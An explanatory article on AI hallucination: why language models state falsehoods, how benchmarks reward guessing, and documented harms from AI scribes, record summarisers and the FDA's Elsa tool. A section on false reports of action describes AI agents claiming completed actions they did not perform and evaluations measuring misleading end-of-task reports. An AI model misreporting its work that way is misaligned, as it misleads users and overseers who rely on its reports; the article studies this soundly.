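# Consequences of AI hallucination in medicine, industrial control, finance and travel

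## What a hallucination is and how it turns into harm

A hallucination is AI output that states something false or unsupported as fact. The term is now most familiar from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. These programs learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and then generate new text. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and the national cyber security agencies that advise industrial plants define the term similarly.

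Hospitals, drug reviewers, brokers and airlines use language models, so a model's false statement can end up in a patient's record or a customer's travel plans. Whether it causes harm depends on who reads it, whether anyone checks it and what people do next.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of documents. Nothing in this loop checks whether the text is true, so the same calculation can produce a true date or a false one in equally fluent prose.

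Many facts follow a pattern or are often repeated, and language models do well on these but badly on isolated facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, turned this observation into a theorem. Split all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Now use the model as a judge: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. Try the judge on a pile in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors, and call its share of wrong verdicts $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?"). The rate at which the model itself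 generates errors then obeys

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half pile. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the pile, but the judge passes it only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is twice as much. The same factor applies to valid texts that the judge wrongly rejects, up to the two correction terms. The first, $|V|/|E|$, is small wherever there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The second, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to texts above the threshold. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. So if the training data provide no way to tell true from false, a well-pretrained model will generate falsehoods, even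 if every document it learned from was accurate.

The bound is more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Facts about an obscure clinical trial or a small hotel appear much less often, so models are more likely to get them wrong.

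### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Developers refine a pretrained model before release, partly with human ratings of its answers, and this post-training reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucination largely to how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

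OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a quiz of 4,326 factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place o4-mini two points ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

The proposed solution is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, added an experiment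 with four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected this method.

The trade-off persists in newer models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

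Scoring is probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings can reward a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises more pessimistic work, including a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions are closer than they seem, since the disagreement depends largely on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. The theorem about pretraining also allows for abstention: a model that abstains wherever it is unsure has a large $\delta$, and the bound no longer constrains its error rate. There is also evidence that larger models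 have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions. However, a model that abstained at every doubt would be safe but not very useful, so developers have to balance the two.

### Kinds of hallucination, and what is not one

Researchers often separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Sorting hallucinations by what a person would need in order to catch them is more practical for tracing harm.

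An invented source is a hallucination that cites a study, rule or document that does not exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. The form of a citation is easy to learn because it follows a regular pattern, but a particular title is an isolated fact. A reader can expose the error in about a minute, but only by searching for the document.

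An unfaithful summary adds to or contradicts the record it should condense. The right facts are in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the error. Models can fail in the same way on a task as simple as counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that first writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. To catch an unfaithful summary, a reader has to check it against the original record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

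A false report of action is an AI system's claim to have done something it has not done, such as booking a seat. The risk grows with AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions through other software as well as producing text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes two relevant tests. One counts misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions. The other gives the model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and records how often the final message fails to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did four times worse than Astra on the coding test and ten times worse on the search test. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, so these ratios don't show how often either model makes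 false reports in ordinary use. The text of a false booking report will look fine, so a person has to check the booking system to catch it.

News reports often describe other AI failures as hallucinations too. An omission leaves out a relevant fact, as when every sentence in a medical note is true but the note doesn't mention an allergy. An outdated fact was once true, like a fare rule that the airline has since changed. Bad judgement is poor advice based on correct facts, such as telling a retired saver to put everything into one share. These failures need different remedies. Checking citations won't reveal an omission, and newer data won't correct bad judgement. Some researchers still define hallucination very broadly. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any instance in which a model generates misleading medical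 content, which includes outdated facts and some bad judgement.

The usual technical remedy is grounding, which means making a model answer from supplied documents or live data and cite them. Grounding helps with isolated facts, such as a person's birthday, because the fact is now in the prompt. It also helps with outdated facts. However, the model can still summarise the right document unfaithfully, or the search can fail without the user knowing. Kim and colleagues found that adding search could reduce hallucination in medical tasks but left a non-trivial amount. Search helped less when a model failed to reconcile the retrieved text with what it had learned in training.

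### From output to harm

A chain of five terms connects a model's output to a loss:

**expected harm = outputs × share with a serious false statement × share not caught × share acted on × average loss**

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital group generates a million notes a year, one per patient, and 1% of them, or 10,000, contain a serious false statement. Clinicians who review the notes catch 80% of these, so 2,000 get through. Somebody acts on 5% of those, which affects 100 patients. If the average loss per affected patient is $5,000, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. This harm occurs even though 99% of the notes contain no serious false statement and clinicians catch most of the ones that do.

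The formula helps identify which factor an intervention changes. Better models and grounding lower the share of false statements. Human review, in which a person checks the output before anyone relies on it, lowers the share not caught. A rule against changing a prescription based only on an AI-written note would lower the share acted on.

The terms affect one another. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias, and a good track record gives them more reason to. A clinician who finds a mistake in every hundredth note has more cause to read closely than one who has signed off thousands of clean notes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model halves the error rate to 0.5%, and that reviewers relax and catch 60% of the errors instead of 80%. There are now 5,000 false notes, but 2,000 get through as before, and the same 100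 patients are affected.

Other links in the chain also depend on each other in ways that increase harm. Plausible false statements are more likely to survive review, and they are also the ones people act on. A more reliable model gets used more, which raises the number of outputs. Sometimes the dependence reduces harm, as when staff check a chemotherapy dose more carefully than a dietary note because the possible loss is greater. Because of these dependencies, multiplying averages across a whole hospital or bank can give a badly wrong estimate, and it is safer to work through the chain separately for each type of output.

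### What the published rates measure

Published hallucination rates speak mainly to the second term of the chain, and a rate means little without its denominator. The SimpleQA results that OpenAI published yield three different figures for each model:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
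| questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |

All three are legitimate. The first measures how often a question gets a false answer, the second how far a user can trust the answers the model gives, and the third how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

The best-known current benchmark of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the third definition, dividing wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct. It also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalises refusals. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. The difference implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate by the firm's definition is therefore roughly 57%, because it gave wrong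 answers to about 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, so they got at most about 4% of all questions wrong.

A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model is useful, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, from around September 2026, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly. The best models have still improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, they scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The leading score has since risen to 67, even though the firm removed the easiest questions in October 2026.

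Models rank differently on different tasks. The software company Vectara tests how faithfully models summarise a document they are given. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a blog post and a weaker source than the benchmarks it relays, gives mid-2026 hallucination rates on that test of 5.5% for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of the three but came second in the post's comparison of net scores for factual recall. A hospital choosing a model to summarise records would therefore learn little from the recall ranking.

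Tests of AI in medicine vary just as much. *Multi model assurance analysis* tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and a short safety reminder in the prompt cut such answers nearly in half (Medical Economics, 2025). This measures how easily a model goes along with a user's mistake, not how often it introduces its own.

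Kim and colleagues ran 11 models through seven medical tasks. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine, so training on medical text did not guarantee reliability. They also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current models. The survey is less dated, but it is small, and it recorded what clinicians had seen and believed rather than counting injuries.

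Even the rate for a single new model can be hard to establish. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that the figure dropped to 2% that afternoon and was back at 4.2% by the next day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of test items.

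According to the system card, OpenAI built its factuality test from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in everyday use and warns against reading them as production rates. The test is good for comparing Astra with Sol, and Astra makes substantially fewer errors on it. To find the second term of the harm formula for its own use, a hospital or airline would have to measure it on its own notes or bookings.

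## AI scribes and record summaries that write false facts into medical records

Doctors use language models as AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and as record summarisers, which condense existing documents such as a hospital letter or several years of notes. Either can produce a summary that doesn't match its source, and the next doctor or nurse who reads a false statement in the record has little reason to doubt it.

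A doctor with an AI scribe can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Summarisers appeal because charts have become very long. Lammert (2025) reports that one patient in five arrives with around 200,000 words of clinical notes. Scribes have spread quickly. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents to an online survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners regularly used one in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use in the NHS and that Healthwatch England, the official patients' watchdog, found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

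### From consultation to record

The patient first consents to the use of an AI scribe. A microphone then records the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a note under the usual headings, such as history, examination, assessment and plan. Drafting takes about a minute for a 15-minute consultation, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology. The clinician is then supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it. The signed note goes into the patient's electronic record, often by copy and paste, and can supply the text of a referral or a letter to the family doctor. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* opens with a visit in which the doctor also showed the patient the AI summary at the end.

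Errors can begin with speech recognition. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples from a Dutch-language clinic, where the scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a remark that the patient reported no fun. A doctor will probably notice those errors, but other substitutions look sensible. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes, one of which replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

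The language model can add errors of its own when it turns the transcript into a note. Two of the three scribes wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. On one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Australian doctors told the insurer Avant about a similar case involving a neurological examination that never took place, according to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*. This probably happens because notes usually have findings under that heading, so the model is likely to write some whether or not anyone examined the patient.

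Gaps in the audio can also lead scribes to record false facts. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Scribes also recorded plans as completed events, such as a heart tracing that the clinician had not yet arranged.

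Once a note is signed, a false statement in it can spread. A letter can carry it to another practice, and a diagnosis code based on it can put the patient on a screening list. Another language model may later summarise the note. Eyal Klang, who leads generative AI at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and colleagues found that current models can accept a clearly wrong claim if it appears in confident medical language. A summariser could therefore amplify an error that a person or an earlier AI left in the record (HIT Consultant, 2026).

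Record summarisers may also fail to read the whole record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early version of one at UC San Diego Health. It ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle 8,192 tokens, including its own answer. That is roughly 6,000 words, or 3% of a 200,000-word chart. Newer models accept far more text, but a product may still select only some of the notes.

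### Two false entries and how they came to light

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment with a urologist. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read a letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor. It stated that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms (regularly taking very small amounts) and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green has never taken them. Cockburn (2026) reported the case for the broadcaster ABC in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, and Gefen retold it.

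The urologist sent the letter without noticing the claim, and Green found it herself. When she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, writing that the error seemed to come from dictation or transcription but that it was not possible to determine exactly how it got there. The software may have misheard a word or invented a sentence, and the source of the link to the bleeding is also unclear. That link made the error more dangerous, because a family doctor who accepted it would have had less reason to look for the real cause.

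The known harm to Green was distress and worry. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs in a medical document would damage her case. Gefen reports no loss of payments and no wrong treatment.

In the second case, the AI was summarising a document, not a conversation. A healthy London man in his mid-20s received an invitation to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, although he had never had the condition. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reviewed his records for *Fortune*. The false diabetes diagnosis came from a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health, whose software helps general practices process incoming documents by suggesting a summary and codes for the patient's file.

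The entry appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention that illness. According to Annie's summary, he had chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina due to coronary artery disease. The summary also listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with doses. It attributed the source document to a "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode. The address looks like placeholder text from a sample letter, so the model may have made up a generic patient instead of misreading a real patient's record. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, and the cause remains unknown.

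Matthew Noble, a doctor representing the NHS, told Nolan that the employee who prepares summaries at the practice noticed the mistake and began correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error and said that a person must review every document before anyone files it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI's summaries are completely wrong. The two views are compatible, since the employee did make a mistake, but it mattered only because almost every line of the draft was false.

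The day after the man opened the invitation, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned his diabetes diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his record and found the false entry. The only harm was a needless invitation and a brief worry, but an emergency doctor who relied on the entry could have treated him for heart disease or assumed he was taking drugs that he was not.

Neither practice stopped the false statement, and luck played a part in both discoveries. Green read a letter addressed to another doctor, and a nurse questioned the London man's diagnosis at a blood test he had already booked. KFF Health News sensibly advises patients to check their visit summaries and report mistakes, but this is an unreliable safeguard because, as the NHS worker told Nolan, many elderly or less literate patients might not realise anything was wrong.

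### How often the drafts are wrong

These two incidents are little guide to how often such errors occur. Researchers have tried to measure the rate by checking AI notes against the conversations or records they were based on, but the results range from about 1% to more than 40%, largely because the studies count different things.

The lowest figure, hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from the transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 contained a hallucination. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody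 corrected them.

Omissions were more common than hallucinations but usually less serious. GPT-4 left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and the doctors classed 17% of these omissions as major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. Almost a third of hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something from the consultation.

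A rate per sentence makes the problem look small, but the average note had 29 sentences. If the hallucinations had been spread randomly, about 35% of notes would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower, because the errors clustered in a few bad set-ups. One of these, in which the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

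In the study, one set of instructions led to four major hallucinations in 25 notes. With the same model, a revised set that asked for precise wording and told the model to write "unknown" where information was missing led to one. The fact-extraction method led to 25 major hallucinations. A hospital therefore cannot judge a scribe by its model alone, because the vendor's instructions also make a large difference.

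Asgari and colleagues had a commercial interest in the study, as all of them listed an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that sells AI scribes, and some of the instructions they tested came from its product. They also refined the instructions on the same small set of consultations they used to report results, so the best set-ups might do worse on new patients. Checking every sentence by hand is still a careful method, and the overall rate of 1.47% includes the failed experiments.

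*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly selected visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. Of these summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% omitted relevant information, and only a third were free of any error. Most errors were minor. They averaged 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

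GPT-4 is now an old model, but the newer products that Fox and colleagues tested also made errors. In the summer of 2026, they ran 142 consultations through three scribes. Some were British consultations with real clinicians and actor patients, some were American, and some were scenarios the researchers wrote. A language model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, and two models from different developers then tried to refute each one. Of the 5,898 possible errors that reached this stage, 618 survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of them.

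That figure also includes omissions, which made up 23% of the surviving findings. Wrong or invented statements made up 63%. Problems with allergies and medicines were the largest group. In one note, a scribe halved the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. In another, it replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates in many real clinics. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

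Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. One, who co-wrote the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was not involved in it, upheld all 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real failures, so the strict test may have thrown out many genuine errors. But Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

They then tested how much the result depended on their method. When they gave the same model the same evidence but a lenient instruction for judging candidate failures instead of a strict one, the share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, so "one note in three" holds only for one strict definition. The study is still good evidence that current scribes regularly invent clinical facts, because the individual examples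 hold up when a person compares them with the transcript.

Record summaries may be worse. In August 2026 Bodanki and colleagues posted a preprint evaluating Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into hospital records, across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog summary of the work, reports that the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content, roughly one claim each, and that an automated detector flagged 11.79% of those units as hallucinations. The 12% in the headline is therefore a share of units, not of summaries or patients. An average summary had about 60 units, of which about seven were flagged.

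The detector is the weak point because the researchers validated it against physicians' judgements on only five summaries, containing 295 units. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the units and disagreed on nine. Assuming the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all misses. Both figures are far above Asgari's 1.47%, although the two studies differ in the task, the unit and the method of checking.

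The tool's summaries were also incomplete and inconsistent. On average it used 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. When the researchers had it summarise the same record again, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs of summaries matched in meaning, so two doctors who open the same chart at different times could read different histories.

### How notes written by people compare

Clinicians also make mistakes in notes, so a fair test compares AI drafts with what they would have written. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. Their own GPT-4 notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, and the best set-ups did better. The comparison favours the AI, but each study used different reviewers, and Fox's experiment showed how much counts can vary with the reviewer's standard.

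Studies in which the same people judge both AI and human notes are more reliable, but their results differ. Fox and colleagues describe a comparison by an AI scribe vendor in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In another study they cite, 30 raters who did not know which notes came from AI scored 11 AI scribes below human note-takers on every measure of quality.

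Studies of AI-generated hospital discharge summaries have had mixed results, though two found higher ratings with AI. Imperial College London reports a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, half with an AI summary and half with the original. Twelve doctors, who did not know which was which, approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' own with only minor changes. In South Korea, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and by editing AI drafts. The AI-assisted notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the handwritten notes 4.20, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine.

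In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result from a pilot of an AI tool on 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited the AI summaries less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. Junior doctors often write discharge summaries in a hurry, so a clear and complete AI draft can easily look better overall while still containing more false statements.

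AI scribes also make different kinds of errors from doctors. A tired doctor may forget to write down an allergy or copy out an old medication list, but is much less likely to describe a rash after a phone call in which nobody could see it. Colleagues have learned to expect the usual human slips, but they have had little practice with well-organised notes about examinations that never happened.

### What reviewers catch

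Health services usually answer these concerns by saying that a clinician reviews and signs each note. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025), for example, makes clinicians responsible for the safe use of scribes and lists timely review of all AI summaries among the safeguards. This defence holds only if clinicians do the review and find the errors. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use scribes, concludes that the published evidence addresses neither condition.

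*For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may catch fewer of a language model's errors. Many transcription errors look wrong on the page, like the Dutch patient's "plant care", whereas a language model generates text that fits its context, which makes its errors harder to notice.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the preprint of a trial from October 2026. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to ordinary discharge documents or to AI drafts that a doctor then edited. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

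In the harm formula, the share not caught was 18% for added statements and 73% for abbreviations. Each figure is based on only 22 errors, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A single average would hide the difference, and a hospital that tested its reviewers only with invented symptoms would overestimate how many errors they catch.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it corresponds to something in the original. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an AI advice tool in African primary care, the model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". That mistake would be obvious in the notes of a boy with a cough, but many abbreviations have two meanings that both make sense for the same patient.

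The trial's doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which shows that a doctor can edit a note and still overlook errors in it. Hospitals that track how much clinicians change AI drafts are therefore not measuring whether the notes are accurate.

The trial's researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5%, which would affect many patients in a busy department. The trial covered one hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

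Some reassuring studies relied on safety ratings from the physicians who used the AI drafts, so their ratings would miss the errors that physicians overlook and that therefore reach patients. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. At Stanford, physicians who received daily AI drafts of discharge summaries reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The researchers concluded that such tools may carry "minimal safety risk", as epocrates (2026) reports.

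Physicians can also remove useful material when they review a draft. In the Korean study, the notes that physicians had edited scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited AI drafts (4.23 against 4.34). Omissions in the AI draft are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to remember what is missing without a cue on the page.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Doctors can notice the benefits of scribes more easily than the errors. Gefen describes a study of 263 clinicians at six US health systems in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group and relied on the clinicians' own reports, so some of the drop may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. At the Dutch-language cardiology clinic, documentation took about 30% less time per visit. But Enrico Coiera, who studies medical AI at Macquarie University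 in Sydney, argues in the university's *AI scribes in healthcare* that scribes may not save time but can lighten the burden of documentation and help prevent burnout.

Careful review uses up some of the time that AI scribes save. In the simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which comes to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Epocrates reports that the Stanford researchers warned the benefit could disappear if employers respond by adding patients. Adding patients would also leave less time to check each draft.

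In the Bodanki study, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed were comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. That looks like too much trust in a tool whose summaries contain about seven suspect claims on average, though Yesil Science presents the figure as a sign of distrust because more than half were not comfortable doing so.

Checking a summary of a long record can be slow even when the AI is right. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes a senior doctor in Shenzhen whose AI assistant cited a specific finding from a spinal scan. The doctor did not remember it from the radiology reports and thought it was a hallucination. He searched the record and found similar wording in a neurologist's note. Because the assistant had not shown where the phrase came from, a true statement took almost as much effort to check as a false one. Sun and Sun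 recommend linking every important claim to its source, with the document type and date, and marking the model's inferences separately.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a nursing handover tool at a hospital group in Taiwan sometimes generated an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told the model to introduce no new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, and the tool now displays the recorded measurements directly. The model still summarises radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

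## The US drug regulator's AI assistant and invented clinical studies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its reviewers read drug applications that can fill hundreds of thousands of pages. On 2 June 2025 the agency gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help with the reading. Within two months, some staff had told reporters that Elsa cited clinical studies that do not exist.

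A wrong decision about a drug can affect everyone who takes it, so it can endanger more people than a wrong entry in a medical record, which usually endangers one patient. There is fairly good evidence that Elsa has generated false statements, but no public evidence that these statements changed a decision.

### What staff use Elsa for

Elsa is a chatbot for reading, writing and summarising. At launch, the FDA listed uses such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, speeding up reviews of clinical trial protocols and choosing which sites to inspect. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, quoted a reviewer who said that a task that had taken two to three days "now takes six minutes", according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*. It is unclear from the quote whether the six minutes included checking the answer.

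Makary wanted AI to do more. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* reports that he and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for biological medicines, published a plan that month for AI to make a "first-pass" over application documents, which can exceed 500,000 pages.

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports mixed staff accounts of Elsa's first days. When two senior officials asked Elsa who led the agency, it named Robert Califf, a former commissioner. Elsa ran on Anthropic's model Claude at the time and had no information about events after April 2024, so this answer was only out of date. But Elsa also named Stacy Amin as chief counsel, which the cut-off doesn't explain, because she had left in 2021.

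### Studies and guidance that did not exist

In CNN's report of 23 July 2025, three employees said that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, and one source said that "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Futurism reports that another employee complained of losing time to the extra vigilance. CNN had spoken to six current and former staff, three of whom found Elsa helpful for notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. These experiences are compatible, because someone who attended a meeting can check the notes from memory but has to search for a cited study to check it.

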